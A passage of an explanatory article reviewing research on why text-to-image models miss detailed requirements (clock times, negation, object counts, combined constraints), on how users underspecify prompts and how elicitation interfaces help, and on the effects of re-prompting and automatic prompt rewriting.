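The generators are now old, so the accuracy figures shouldn't be applied to current models. The prompts also gave only the name of each style, so the study tested whether the generators could draw a Doric capital when asked for one, but not whether they would follow an instruction to leave out the leaves.

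### Do clocks and wine glasses still fail?

Advertisements almost always show watches at 10:10. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) tested how closely generated images follow this pattern, using 52 models in October 2026. Each prompt described three identical clocks. When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67 per cent of the images.

Cazzaniga then asked for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. The 20 current models got all three clocks right in 34 per cent of images when the prompt gave the times in digits. Describing each hand's position in words did no better, at 30 per cent. Adding a drawn diagram to that description raised this to 75 per cent.

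The table shows results for six of the models.

| Model | Clocks at 10:10 when the prompt gave no time | Images with all three clocks right (times in digits) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 of 27 | 9 of 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 of 27 | 9 of 9 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 22 of 27 | 7 of 9 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 24 of 27 | 0 of 9 |
| Flux.2 Max | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 9 |

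A model can strongly favour a typical image and still follow instructions. Seedream 5 Pro nearly always drew clocks at 10:10 when no time was specified, but drew other times perfectly on request. Ideogram 4.5 had only a weak tendency to draw 10:10 and still got no image fully right, so its problem seems to be turning a time into hand positions. Across the 20 current models, 309 clocks were wrong or unreadable when the prompt used digits, and 136 of them (44 per cent) showed 10:10, so the tendency to draw the typical time accounts for less than half of the errors.

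Two versions of OpenAI's GPT 2.5 got every clock right in all 54 images generated from times written in digits, including a repeat of the test on a second platform. The problem can therefore be solved, but the results don't show how OpenAI did it. AI models read the clocks and agreed at least 96 per cent of the time, but Cazzaniga had not yet had people check a sample of the agreed readings. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) found a similar bias in older models. When asked for various times, Flux.2 drew 10:10 on 48 per cent of its readable clocks and Nano Banana on 47 per cent.

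The evidence on wine glasses is weaker. Pyatko (2025) reported in *Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion to Generate Full Wine Glasses* that GPT-4o filled the glass almost or completely to the brim, while Flux and Gemini 2.5 Flash could not. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Why Can’t ChatGPT*, a user said the model that replaced DALL-E had resolved the problem. OpenRouter's *All benchmarks* still includes a glass filled to the rim among its image tests, to check whether a model follows the prompt or defaults to what it usually draws.

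An undated hobbyist post, *Follow Up*, reports that Google's newer Nano Banana 2 left some space at the top of the glass when asked for a "full glass of wine". Whether this is a failure is debatable, because a full glass in a restaurant usually has space at the top too, so a fair test has to ask for wine up to the brim.

### Why "no armrests" can produce armrests

Words in captions usually name things in the picture. For a model trained on captions, "armrests" is therefore strong evidence that a picture contains armrests, but "no" rarely indicates anything about what the picture contains.

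The results of *NegT2IBench* fit this explanation. Across 11 open models, accuracy on prompts with one colour requirement was 85.0 per cent when the prompt asked for the colour ("a red cup") and 31.3 per cent when it excluded the colour ("a non-red cup"). The test used ten colours, so a model that ignored the requirement and picked a colour at random would have avoided the excluded one about 90 per cent of the time. Mentioning the colour seems to have made it more likely to appear, but the benchmark doesn't test this directly because it has no control prompt without a colour.

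This differs from the pull towards the typical. Many children's chairs have no armrests, so a typical one might well match the designer's request, and the word "armrests" could itself introduce the error.

Gautam and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, one asking for something and the other ruling it out, such as a desk with and without a lamp. For two open models, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512, people still saw the unwanted thing in 87 per cent of the images from negated prompts. Open models did better when the prompt named an opposite, such as "dirty" instead of "clean", than when it used a phrase like "no streetlights", possibly because they had learned what "dirty" looks like from captions.

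Commercial models did somewhat better. The researchers used software to measure how strongly the thing appeared under the positive prompt, then subtracted how strongly it appeared under the negated one, so a perfect score would be 1. On the same prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and three open models averaged 0.027. The absolute scores are hard to interpret because they changed little when the images really changed, and they often differed from people's judgments of individual cases. The ranking is more useful, although the human check did not include any commercial models.

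A better text encoder may not be enough, because the generator still has to learn what to draw when the encoder's output means "not red". In *NegT2IBench*, giving Stable Diffusion 1.5 an encoder trained to recognise negation raised overall accuracy only from 14.5 to 14.9 per cent, though the two versions also used different guidance settings.

### Why "exactly five slots" can produce six

Vatsa and colleagues argue that attention has no step that counts objects one by one, so the model has to represent number indirectly. They report that error grows as the number of objects raised to a power between 1.2 and 1.5, so doubling the number of objects would multiply the error by 2.3 to 2.8.

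Wadhwa and colleagues offer a more concrete explanation for crowded pictures. If a model places *n* objects at random in *M* possible regions, some will land in the same region and merge. The expected number lost is approximately

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2M}$$

With 100 regions, a picture of five objects would lose 0.1 objects on average, and a picture of 20 would lose about 1.9, roughly 19 times as many. Arranging objects in a grid should reduce these collisions, and grid prompts scored 0.45, against 0.31 and 0.32 for other guided layouts. *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) also found that counts were more accurate in regular arrangements. When asked for 12 to 30 objects, Qwen-Image drew the exact number in 37 per cent of its complete grids and 13 per cent of its other images.

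Slots are parts of a chair, and a model may have learned a typical number of them along with the chair's general appearance. That could explain why it drew a sixth slot when asked for five. Collisions can't explain the extra slot, because they only remove objects. Difficulty with counting also seems an unlikely cause, because five is a small number and Gemini-3-Pro-Image did very well on the plain counting prompts in *LogicVal*.

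There is some evidence that image generators also make other familiar objects more typical than requested. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) used Gemini to make pictures that broke expectations, such as animals with a changed number of legs. The failures were consistent with a bias toward familiar forms, although the researchers also rejected images for being ambiguous or of poor quality. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) found that ChatGPT had become much better at such requests between November 2024 and July 2025, though it was still imperfect.

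### Does accuracy collapse when requirements combine?

The chair combines counts, positions and absences. Vatsa and colleagues claim that accuracy on such combinations is even lower than the separate success rates would predict. They measure the interference as

$$\rho=\frac{F_{\text{joint}}}{F_{\text{count}}\times F_{\text{spatial}}\times F_{\text{negation}}}$$

where each *F* is a success rate. If a model succeeds 70 per cent of the time on each kind of requirement and the errors are independent, it should meet all three 34 per cent of the time. With ρ at 0.58, this falls to 20 per cent. These numbers are an illustration, however, and not the result of an experiment.

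*NegT2IBench* allows a rough check, though not for counting. FLUX.2-dev got 76.3 per cent of images right when the prompt contained one positive statement and 42.6 per cent when it contained one negated statement. Multiplying those rates gives the expected success rates for prompts with two statements, assuming that success on one statement doesn't affect success on the other.

| Statements in the prompt | Expected if independent | Measured | ρ |
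|---|---|---|---|
| Two positive | 58% | 50% | 0.86 |
| One positive, one negated | 33% | 23% | 0.70 |
| Two negated | 18% | 24% | 1.31 |

Positive and negated statements interfere somewhat when a prompt mixes them, but no interference is visible when both statements are negated. The calculation is crude because it averages over six kinds of requirement, and some of the longer prompts also contain an extra object. Still, accuracy falls mostly because the chances of meeting each requirement multiply.

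The survey also concludes that making models larger won't be enough to solve the problem. GPT 2.5 can now draw at least one difficult combination, since its clocks were perfect and each image needed six hands at unusual angles. OpenAI has not disclosed enough to show whether scale or a change of method made the difference.

### Training on what people like

Developers often refine a model by collecting votes on pairs of images and training it to produce more images like the winners. Since voters may pick the more attractive chair without counting its slots, this training can reward a chair with six slots when the prompt asked for five. Vatsa and colleagues write that people often prefer attractive but incorrect images, and that researchers have not properly measured the trade-off between attractiveness and correctness.

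The evidence that this makes models follow instructions less closely is indirect. *NegT2IBench* compared automatic scores, including some that predict human preferences, with human judgements of accuracy. The best correlation was only 0.28, and the scores did not indicate whether an image met a negated requirement. A generator trained to raise such a score would therefore learn little about leaving out armrests, but this doesn't show that it would get worse at leaving them out.

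Attractiveness and accuracy can also improve together. *Fine-T2I* (2026) describes a dataset of more than 6 million image-text pairs, filtered for both visual quality and how well the text matched the image. Human evaluators found that fine-tuning on these selected examples, rather than on preference votes, improved image quality and instruction-following across several models.

Pyatko tried to make votes reflect specific requirements when training Stable Diffusion to draw full wine glasses. The experiment used 12,800 pairs of images, and either people or GPT-4o chose the better image in each pair. The judges followed five criteria in order of priority: one glass, a side view, a proper stem with the whole bowl visible, a full glass, and wine as the liquid. Training produced fuller glasses with both kinds of judge. When Pyatko asked only which image matched the prompt better, without the criteria,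 training collapsed with both.

People preferred the images from the version trained on human votes, but the evaluation did not count how many glasses were full. Pyatko works for Rapidata, which sells this kind of human feedback. In a run with a different training method, the glasses were completely full, but the liquid looked more like beer. The model may have met the unusual requirement by switching to a drink that people often photograph in a full glass.

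Other developers train models directly on checks of whether an image meets the requirements. *ABACUS* (2026) describes a model that both counts objects and generates images, with its counts used as a reward during training. If the counts are right, this avoids rewarding a beautiful image with the wrong number of objects. An unreliable check can introduce new errors. In Pyatko's experiment, GPT-4o could not tell whether the whole bowl of a glass was inside the frame, and the model trained on its choices began to draw glasses that ran off the edge.

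## How much of the specification was never in the prompt?

Some of the details that come out wrong were never in the prompt. Hegemann and colleagues point out that even a coherent prompt often leaves important parts of what the user wants implicit. Users may forget a requirement, lack the words for it, or not have decided yet. Some newer systems ask users questions before generating an image, and people who use them tend to feel more in control of the result. However, the main studies of these systems measured people's impressions and the general likeness of the images, not how many fine details were right.

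People also leave things out when they write for a human designer. Hegemann and colleagues asked 100 crowd workers to imagine commissioning a birthday invitation, choose three pictures as inspiration and explain how the designer should use each one. Some wrote a paragraph, while others wrote a single word such as "colors". For *Brief2Design*, six professionals with 10 to 28 years' experience said they deal with vague requests by asking the client for more information, looking at similar past projects and using their own judgement. An ordinary image generator fills the gaps with whatever its training makes likely, without asking.

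### Three gaps between a goal and a prompt

*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) explains why it is hard to write a complete prompt. The "gulf of envisioning" is the distance between what a person first intends and a prompt that would produce a good result. In conventional software, menus and buttons suggest what to do next, but a user facing an empty text box has to imagine both the task and the result. The paper's argument comes from cognitive psychology, so it does not measure how common the problem is. The paper is about language models that write text, but Hegemann and colleagues, including Subramonyam, later applied the same ideas to images.

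One of the gulf's three parts is the capability gap, in which the user doesn't know how to turn a goal into a task the model can carry out. The chair's designer may not know whether the model can count to five, or whether it can use a seat height given in centimetres. People also think of many steps only while they are doing the work. Subramonyam and colleagues give the example of explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich without making one. Someone drawing the chair by hand has to choose a colour for the backrest when they get to it, but someone typing a prompt can easily forget to specify one, as happened in the list of ten requirements.

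In the instruction gap, the user knows what they want but can't express it in words the model will interpret correctly. The designer might picture legs that lean outwards without knowing the word "splayed". Learning the vocabulary is also hard. Liu and colleagues surveyed 159 visual artists and hobbyists, and the most common reason they gave for avoiding tutorials about image generators was confusing terminology, at 37 per cent.

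The intentionality gap occurs when a user has a goal but only a vague idea of what the result should contain, and so has little to judge it against. Suppose the designer had asked only for "a cheerful chair for a nursery", which is about as open as one of the prompts in Chen and colleagues' baby-chair experiment. If the picture showed six slots and a white backrest, the designer could say whether they liked it, but not whether it was correct.

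Planning every detail in advance takes effort, and Subramonyam and colleagues point out that a user who needs only a satisfactory answer may reasonably skip it. Skipping it makes sense for a birthday card, but less so for a chair that a factory will make. The gulf remains even though models have improved. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats it as a core challenge, and calls for interfaces that make models easier to guide and for models that understand their users better.

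### The user or the model?

Mahdavi Goloujeh, Sullivan and Magerko (2024), in *Is It AI or Is It Me?*, interviewed 19 people who already used a text-to-image tool. They found that users had to overcome two barriers: getting the AI to match their intent and learning to write prompts. The question in the paper's title is hard for a user to answer because a failure at either barrier produces a wrong picture. Liu and colleagues, summarising earlier research, write that users are often unsure which of the two caused the failure.

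The uncertainty affects what people try next. In *RePrompt* (2023), participants using DALL·E 2 struggled to understand when and why it failed. If one way of editing the prompt worked, they were likely to keep using it until it stopped working.

*Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (2024) asked users to rate several possible frustrations, including the model misunderstanding how things in the prompt relate to each other and making wrong assumptions where the prompt leaves a gap. These two correspond to the two kinds of failure. A user can often tell them apart by rereading the prompt, but only for requirements the user still remembers, and seeing a finished picture can make those easier to forget.

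### The forgotten clay style

Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) observed this in *RECOMPOSER* while testing a new image-generation interface. They recruited eight professionals from their own organisation, a US technology company. Four were graphic, visual or interface designers, and the others were an art director, an account manager, a marketing manager and a machine-learning engineer. In an interview of about an hour, each person tried an image task from their own work in both a chat interface and the new interface, ReComposer. The researchers varied which interface came first.

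Four of the eight had used image generators, mostly for early ideas that they later discarded, and none had used them for finished work. Their jobs had strict requirements, such as approved fonts and colours, or a character style that the company owned. One visual designer said in 2026 that the tools "get to 90% really quickly" but that the last 10 per cent was very difficult. The figure is the designer's impression, but it fits the pattern described in the 2023 interviews about Midjourney.

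A marketing manager wanted a graphic for a mobile game. Before starting, they enthusiastically described a clay style that would match their existing graphics, but they forgot to put it in the chat prompt, and the model produced an animated style instead. They never corrected the style during the session and were surprised when the researchers pointed out the mismatch.

This is an example of anchoring, in which the first thing a person sees becomes the starting point for what they do next. Subramonyam and colleagues had warned that users might fix on a first output and make only small changes to it, especially if their intentions were vague. The marketing manager had a clear intention and still abandoned it after seeing the picture. The researchers could be sure that the intention came before the image because they had heard it.

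The account manager had a less definite idea. They asked for a customer interaction in their workplace, and the model supplied the people's expressions, apparent demographics and uniforms, all of which matter in a picture for staff training. The account manager then stopped making substantial changes, explaining that they were "just reacting to what it's already created".

### What an editable plan changes

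ReComposer is meant to show users such choices before they see a finished picture. A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, takes the request and generates questions about anything unclear, along with a list of the assumptions it will otherwise use. It then divides the design into parts such as subject, composition, palette, lighting and typography. Each part has its own editor, so the user can drag objects around a layout or pick colours from swatches.

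The user also sets how strictly the image model should follow each part, from "guide" (a loose suggestion) to "locked" (a fixed constraint), or leaves that part out. For the chair, the designer might lock the composition and leave the lighting as a guide. ReComposer combines everything into one prompt, adds any preview pictures, and sends it to Gemini 3 Pro Image or Gemini 3.1 Flash Image.

Six of the eight participants used the planner to correct assumptions before generating an image. The corrections ranged from leaving out text to making the people in a picture reflect the actual workforce. Participants made an average of 11.4 edits with ReComposer and 4.8 in the chat, a statistically significant difference. Li, Ren and colleagues take the extra edits as a sign that people kept refining their designs instead of settling. This fits what participants said, but a tool that needed more correction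 would also produce more edits. The study did not score the final images against a list of requirements, so it cannot show which interface got more details right.

The study's eight participants all came from one company and were using the system for the first time, so the results are better evidence of how anchoring happens than of how often it happens. Li, Ren and colleagues also tested the software on a larger scale, but without anyone to answer its questions. On GenAI-Bench, a set of 1,600 prompts from professional designers, planning made no measurable difference (0.884 with it and 0.883 without). On Qwen-Image-Bench, planning lowered the score from 60.2 to 56.9.

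Lettering was among the details that suffered most. The judge failed 23 per cent of the images it marked for text accuracy when the prompt went straight to the image model, and 46 per cent when it went through the planner. Placeholder words from the preview pictures often ended up in the final image. In normal use, a person would usually type the real wording into the plan, so this is close to a worst case. The result also suggests that planning helps only if someone checks the plan. Without that check, the planner rewrites the prompt automatically and can put the wrong name on a chair that should say MILO.

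### Choosing the most useful question

Asking about everything would take too long, so a system has to decide which questions are worth the user's time. Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, treat this as a mathematical problem. Elicitation means asking users questions to find requirements they haven't stated. Their system keeps a list, *R*<sub>t</sub>, of the features it knows about at step *t* and the value of each one, such as "seat colour: teal". A language model suggests other features that might matter and imagines several complete designs that would fit the list. The system uses these imagined designs to estimate how likely the user is to choose each answer, and how much the feature affects the result. It then gives each possible question *q* a score:

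$$\text{score}(q)=-\alpha_q\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i\log p_i$$

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the estimated probability that the user will choose answer *i* out of *m* options, and α<sub>q</sub> is the importance of the feature, similar to the weight that M R and colleagues give each detail. The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy, which measures uncertainty. It is zero if one answer has probability 1 and highest if all answers are equally likely.

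Suppose the designer has already given all ten requirements for the chair. The table shows three questions the system might consider next, with invented probabilities and weights.

| Possible question | Estimated answers | Entropy (bits) | Importance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the backrest? | Teal 40%, white 30%, bare wood 20%, orange 10% | 1.85 | 0.9 | 1.66 |
| What is the shell made of? | Plywood 80%, plastic 20% | 0.72 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
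| What is under the feet? | Felt, rubber, plastic or nothing, 25% each | 2.00 | 0.1 | 0.20 |

The feet are the most uncertain detail, but they hardly affect the picture, so the system presents a question about the backrest instead. It shows the designer a picture for each colour, all made from the same random start so that colour is the main difference. If the designer clicks on teal, the system adds "backrest colour: teal" to the list and rescores the remaining questions. The designer can also choose "Other" and type an answer, or edit the list directly.

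When the designer is ready to see a full image, a language model writes guidelines for the particular image model, then uses them to write a prompt that includes every feature on the list.

The formula works poorly for unusual designs, because it makes the system least likely to ask about the requirements that are hardest for a model to guess. Suppose the designer wants the brass button but hasn't mentioned it, and the language model assigns a 97 per cent probability to there being no button. The entropy is then only 0.19 bits, so even with the maximum importance of 1, a question about the button would score lower than the one about the feet.

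### What users and benchmarks found

Wen and colleagues tested the system with 128 people recruited online. Half used it and half wrote their own prompts. Each person had up to 15 minutes to create a design of their choice in a category such as a logo, a poster or an interior. Both groups used FLUX.1, which was no longer a new model.

Participants then gave each of four things a score out of 7, where higher is better. Three of the four correspond to the gaps that Subramonyam and colleagues describe.

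| Rating | Writing prompts | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 4.45 | 5.48 |
| Instruction | 5.09 | 5.85 |
| Intentionality | 3.88 | 4.91 |
| Overall | 4.81 | 5.59 |
| Total (out of 28) | 18.23 | 21.84 |

The total was 19.8 per cent higher for the people who answered questions, and all four differences were statistically significant. Wen and colleagues call this perceived alignment. It partly reflects how well people felt the system helped them form and express an idea, so the images didn't necessarily meet 19.8 per cent more requirements. Intentionality had the lowest score in both groups, which suggests that people still found working out what they wanted the hardest part.

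The researchers found no significant difference in workload between answering questions and writing prompts, though one may still have been more demanding. People who answered questions needed 4.9 rounds of image generation on average, compared with 8.1 for those who wrote prompts. But they answered between ten and eleven questions each, and every option came with its own picture, so the system almost certainly made more images in total. Participants described just over half of the questions as useful.

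One participant started with a 21-word description of a bedroom with a fireplace and a four-poster bed. After six rounds, the prompt was 160 words long and specified pastel murals, a stone fireplace surround and lighting under the furniture. So most of the final specification was missing from the first prompt, though the participant may not have wanted all of it at the start.

For the benchmarks, Wen and colleagues replaced users with the language model GPT-4o-mini, which answered questions based on a target image or description. The table gives results for 29 professional design tasks from IDEA-Bench. The first two columns measure how closely the images resembled reference images, and VQAScore measures how well they matched a written description. All three scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

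| Method | Similarity (DINOv2) | Similarity (DreamSim) | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.471 | 0.554 | 0.675 |
| Automatic rewriting, no questions | 0.513 | 0.557 | 0.675 |
| Questions chosen without the formula | 0.596 | 0.611 | 0.674 |
| Questions chosen with the formula | 0.613 | 0.621 | 0.678 |

Most of the improvement in similarity came from asking questions at all. The formula added only 0.017 to the DINOv2 score, much less than the reported uncertainty of ±0.14. On DesignBench, a set of 30 more everyday tasks, the whole system raised the same score only from 0.664 to 0.679.

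The scores are also a poor measure of fine detail. A chair with six slots looks much like a chair with five, so it could get a high similarity score. Wen and colleagues similarly warn that the image model was known to have trouble with text, and that the scores for their ticket designs may mainly reflect whether the picture shows a ticket at all.

### When preparation takes too long

Brief2Design shows how much work eliciting requirements can add when time is short. It sorts a client's brief into eight kinds of requirement, including audience, tone and restrictions, and suggests entries for the gaps. The designer then chooses objects, backgrounds, text, typography and composition separately before the system combines them into one image.

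Twelve designers from the Japanese company CyberAgent tried it on briefs that gave them varying amounts of freedom. They also used an ordinary chat interface with the same models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and gpt-image-1. For each brief, they had 15 minutes to produce two different proposals.

| | Brief2Design | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, stricter briefs | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Completed, freer briefs | 9 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
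| Minutes per image, stricter briefs | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Minutes per image, freer briefs | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Support for creativity (out of 100) | 51.3 | 54.0 |

The designers rated the feature that extracted requirements at 4.2 out of 5 for usefulness, the highest rating for any part of the system. They rated the feature that combined the chosen elements at 3.2. The difference in support for creativity was not statistically significant.

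The completion figures probably exaggerate the disadvantage of preparing requirements. The final image alone took 60 to 90 seconds to generate, and one participant submitted nothing because they didn't understand how to upload their work. Time spent preparing also matters more under a 15-minute limit than it would in a real project. Ten extra minutes make little difference to a designer whose chair will be in production for years, though someone making dozens of banner advertisements a day may reasonably prefer the chat.

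The study doesn't show whether the time was well spent, because nobody checked how many of the client's requirements each proposal met. The researchers had told participants to submit images even if the lettering was wrong, since the proposals were only meant for discussing a direction with the client.

### Do users want to decide everything?

Leaving a detail out of the prompt isn't always a problem. The machine-learning engineer in Li, Ren and colleagues' study happily answered questions about the audience for a slide but left the colours to the model because they were "not really good with colors". If the chair's designer would accept any shell material, the material isn't a requirement, and asking about it wastes their time. Some of Wen and colleagues' participants also found the questions too long and wanted the option to skip them.

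This is a good objection to systems that insist on an answer, but a weaker one to systems that show their assumptions and let the user move on. People don't always know in advance which details they care about. The visual designer in the ReComposer study let the planner assume an isometric drawing, which shows objects at an angle, then saw it, realised that they wanted a flat one, and went back to change the plan. A designer who says that any material will do might also change their mind on seeing a chair in shiny plastic.

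Questions can also create preferences. One participant in Wen and colleagues' study said they hadn't thought about lighting until a question made them realise they cared about it. This may be helpful, but it makes the results harder to interpret. If people adjust their wishes to the options they are shown, the final image can match those wishes better without being any closer to what they first had in mind.

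The pictures in a question could also cause anchoring. While the designer compares four backrest colours, all four pictures may show the same chair with the same six slots, because they share a random start. By the time the designer has chosen teal, six slots may seem normal. Wen and colleagues did not test for this. Written questions would avoid the problem, but they would help less when a designer can recognise the right colour and not name it.

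### Requirements that the model still ignores

Elicitation can't help when the user stated a requirement clearly and the model didn't follow it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces uncertainty about what the user wants but doesn't remove the limits of the image model. People who wrote their own prompts complained that images didn't follow instructions and showed the wrong number of people. Some of those who answered questions still reported errors in colours and small elements. One designer using Brief2Design chose a font that the final image didn't reproduce accurately.

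The chair's prompt already specifies "exactly five vertical slots", so a system that asks good questions has nothing to add about the slots. It might find five more requirements, such as the colour of the backrest. If the model met each of the fifteen requirements 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, about 46 per cent of images would meet them all, compared with 60 per cent for the original ten.

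Asking would still be better, because the designer cared about those five details all along. If the model guessed each one correctly half the time, only about 2 per cent of images would have met all fifteen requirements. The calculation assumes that a longer prompt doesn't make the model less accurate on each item, which may be optimistic, since Jiao and colleagues found lower accuracy with longer prompts.

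A written list of requirements also makes it easier to tell where a mistake came from. If "five slots" appears in both the list and the prompt sent to the image model, the designer has no reason to blame their own wording for a sixth slot. The marketing manager could have checked the picture against a list that included "clay".

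## Does rewriting the prompt or generating again work?

When the picture of the child's chair comes out with six slots, the designer can change the prompt (re-prompting) or run the same prompt with a new random start (re-rolling). Re-rolling can fix mistakes that the model makes only occasionally, and re-prompting can help when the first prompt left something out or worded it badly. Neither helps much with a detail that the model gets wrong nearly every time. Software can now check the image and rewrite the prompt automatically, which often works better than re-rolling, as long as the software detects the mistake. Most of the evidence about users comes from people working with 2023 models, so it is a better guide to how users behave than to how today's models respond.

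### What Midjourney users change

*Human Learning by Model Feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2023) examines 169,620 prompts that people typed in a public Midjourney channel between January and March 2023. The paper groups them into 107,051 threads, each a series of attempts at one picture. The average thread had 1.58 prompts, and only 645 threads had ten or more.

Most people therefore tried once or twice, but they may not have been happy with the result. Midjourney returned four small pictures for each prompt, and a user who liked one could request a larger version. Users did this for only about 0.4 prompts per thread on average, so at least six in ten threads had no such request. Threads may also look shorter than they were, because the software usually started a new one when two consecutive prompts had few words in common. Someone who rewrote a prompt from scratch would then seem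 to have moved on to a new picture.

In the 645 long threads, prompts grew longer and their style changed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues offer two explanations. Users may have seen the picture, realised they had left out details, and added them. The longer prompts, longer sentences and more complex grammar fit this explanation. Users may also have picked up wording that suits the model. They used more "magic words", such as "8K" and "highly detailed", which add little to the description of a scene. They also repeated themselves more, and their prompts became more predictable to a language model.

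The researchers conclude that both things happen, but they can't say how much each contributes. Some of the evidence for each is weak. If users were mainly filling gaps, the prompts for the pictures they enlarged might have contained more concrete words than the other prompts, but they didn't. Longer texts also tend to be more predictable, whether or not the writer has adapted.

Some users also seem to have changed their minds. One thread in the paper starts with a logo of a walking tiger and ends with a jumping one in gold and black with its mouth open. The user may not have wanted a jumping tiger at the start, so the extra words may not be repairing an omission. For the chair's designer, adding "teal backrest" would supply a missing detail, but "8K, highly detailed" gives the model no information about the number of slots.

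### Do small changes help?

The Midjourney log can't show whether a change brought the picture closer to what the user wanted, because users' goals weren't recorded. Vodrahalli and Zou (2023), in *ArtWhisperer*, avoided this problem with an online game in which players tried to recreate a target image using Stable Diffusion 2.1. After each prompt, the player saw the new picture and a similarity score out of 100. The game recorded 51,026 prompts for 191 targets. It kept the same random start for each target, so only the words could change the picture. In most products, a new prompt also comes with a new random start, so a user can't tell which of them changed the picture.

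Players tended to make small changes, even when their first prompt had scored badly. On average, a revision raised the score about half the time (48.6 per cent), changed it by less than a point 10.2 per cent of the time, and lowered it the remaining 41 per cent or so of the time. Players could always go back to an earlier version.

The average score rose from 51.9 for players' first prompts to 70.3 for their last. In a related comparison, Vodrahalli and Zou treat a player's last prompt as the best one, so part of the rise may come from picking the highest of about nine scores. Players also reached high scores with very different wordings, which suggests there is no single correct way to describe a picture.

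Trinh, Seidenberger and colleagues (2025), in *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Prompts?*, ran a similar test with 20 university students and Stable Diffusion 3. Each student had ten attempts at each of ten targets, again with a fixed random start. Similarity scores were significantly lower for the first six attempts than for the tenth, but not from the seventh attempt on, so most of the measurable gain came early. Showing students the score as they worked made no significant difference.

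The students also ranked their own pictures. Their favourite came from the ninth or tenth attempt in 65 of 150 cases, more than twice the 30 expected by chance. They may have seen improvements that the scores missed, since the automatic measures agreed only moderately with people's judgments. They may also have favoured the last pictures because they had worked on them the longest. Trinh and colleagues warn that the fixed number of attempts could have biased the later results.

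The task was easier in one respect than generating the chair. The target images came from the same model with the same settings, so a prompt that would reproduce each one was certain to exist. A designer who wants exactly five slots and a brass button can't be sure that any prompt will produce them.

People also stop making small changes when each one takes a long time. Pyae (2026) watched 24 people use Marble, a system that turns text into 3D scenes that users can move through, for *From Prompts to Worlds*. A scene typically took 8 to 16 minutes to generate, and some took more than 30. Participants found it easy to convey a theme or a mood, but hard to control layout, scale and numbers. One asked for a single table and three people on a sofa, but the scene did not reliably match.

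When adjustments like this had no predictable effect, many participants wrote a new prompt instead. One man's second scene looked the same as his first despite his additions, so he started from scratch and got exactly what he wanted. A 3D scene can go wrong in more ways than a picture, and Marble's buttons for reusing a prompt were hard to find, so people may be more patient with an image generator that responds in seconds.

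### A better model or a better prompt?

In December 2023, Jahani, Manning and colleagues ran a much larger copying experiment, reported in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2025). The 1,893 people whose results they analysed each had 25 minutes to reproduce one of 15 target images in at least ten attempts. The researchers randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 silently rewriting the prompts. Everyone received $4, and the top fifth received another $8.

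The researchers scored each prompt by generating ten images from it and averaging their similarity to the target, which removed most of the effect of the random starting point. They measured similarity with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, on a scale where identical images score 1.

People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 (about 0.19 standard deviations) higher than people using DALL-E 2, and their prompts were 24 per cent longer. To separate the effect of the model from that of the prompts, Jahani and colleagues ran each group's prompts through both models.

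| Prompts written for | Images made with | Similarity, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | +0.0020 (not significant) |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0164 |

Giving the old prompts to the new model produced 51 per cent of the gain. The researchers attribute the other 49 per cent to people changing how they wrote their prompts.

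This split depends on which change comes first. If the new prompts come before the new model, the prompts account for only 12 per cent of the gain and the model for 88 per cent. Longer prompts helped only when the model could follow them. The result is therefore a good reason to revise old prompts after switching to a better model, but it doesn't mean better prompts could make up for half of an old model's weaknesses.

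The study also found that after a poor attempt, a moderately different prompt tended to do better than a near copy of the last one, while after a good attempt, staying close to the previous wording worked best. This is only a hint about when to start afresh, because people chose their own prompts and other differences between the prompts could explain the results.

The experiment's main weakness is that CLIP similarity compares whole images, so a small error such as a sixth slot would hardly change the score. Jahani and colleagues repeated their analyses with DreamSim, which is designed to match human judgements of similarity more closely, and got consistent results. A quirk of CLIP is therefore unlikely to have produced the findings. But DreamSim also compares whole images, so neither measure shows how many specific details people got right.

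### When a language model rewrites the prompt

DALL-E 3 users whose prompts were rewritten by GPT-4 scored only 0.0069 higher than the DALL-E 2 group, so automatic rewriting erased 58 per cent of DALL-E 3's advantage (95 per cent confidence interval 40 to 76 per cent). The researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 often added unnecessary details or subtly changed the meaning. The true loss may be larger, because some prompts were also rewritten in the group that was supposed to have no rewriting.

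Rewriting can also help, depending on what information the rewriter has. Jahani and colleagues showed the targets to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could interpret images, and had it write prompts to reproduce them. On the easiest target, its prompts averaged a similarity of 0.944, compared with 0.892 for the participants' prompts. Zhang and colleagues' small models also did much better when prompts followed the format of the captions they were trained on. The silent rewriter in DALL-E 3 had no access to the target or to what the user had in mind, and was meant to make images more attractive and detailed in general.

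Letting a language model rewrite the prompt may suit someone who types "a cheerful chair for a nursery". A designer with ten requirements has already made most of the decisions, so rewriting can remove more than it can add. DALL-E 3 is now old, and newer language models may be less likely to alter a detailed prompt, but the experiment doesn't test them.

### How many tries does it take?

If each image has a probability *p* of meeting every requirement, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* images does so is

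$$1-(1-p)^n$$

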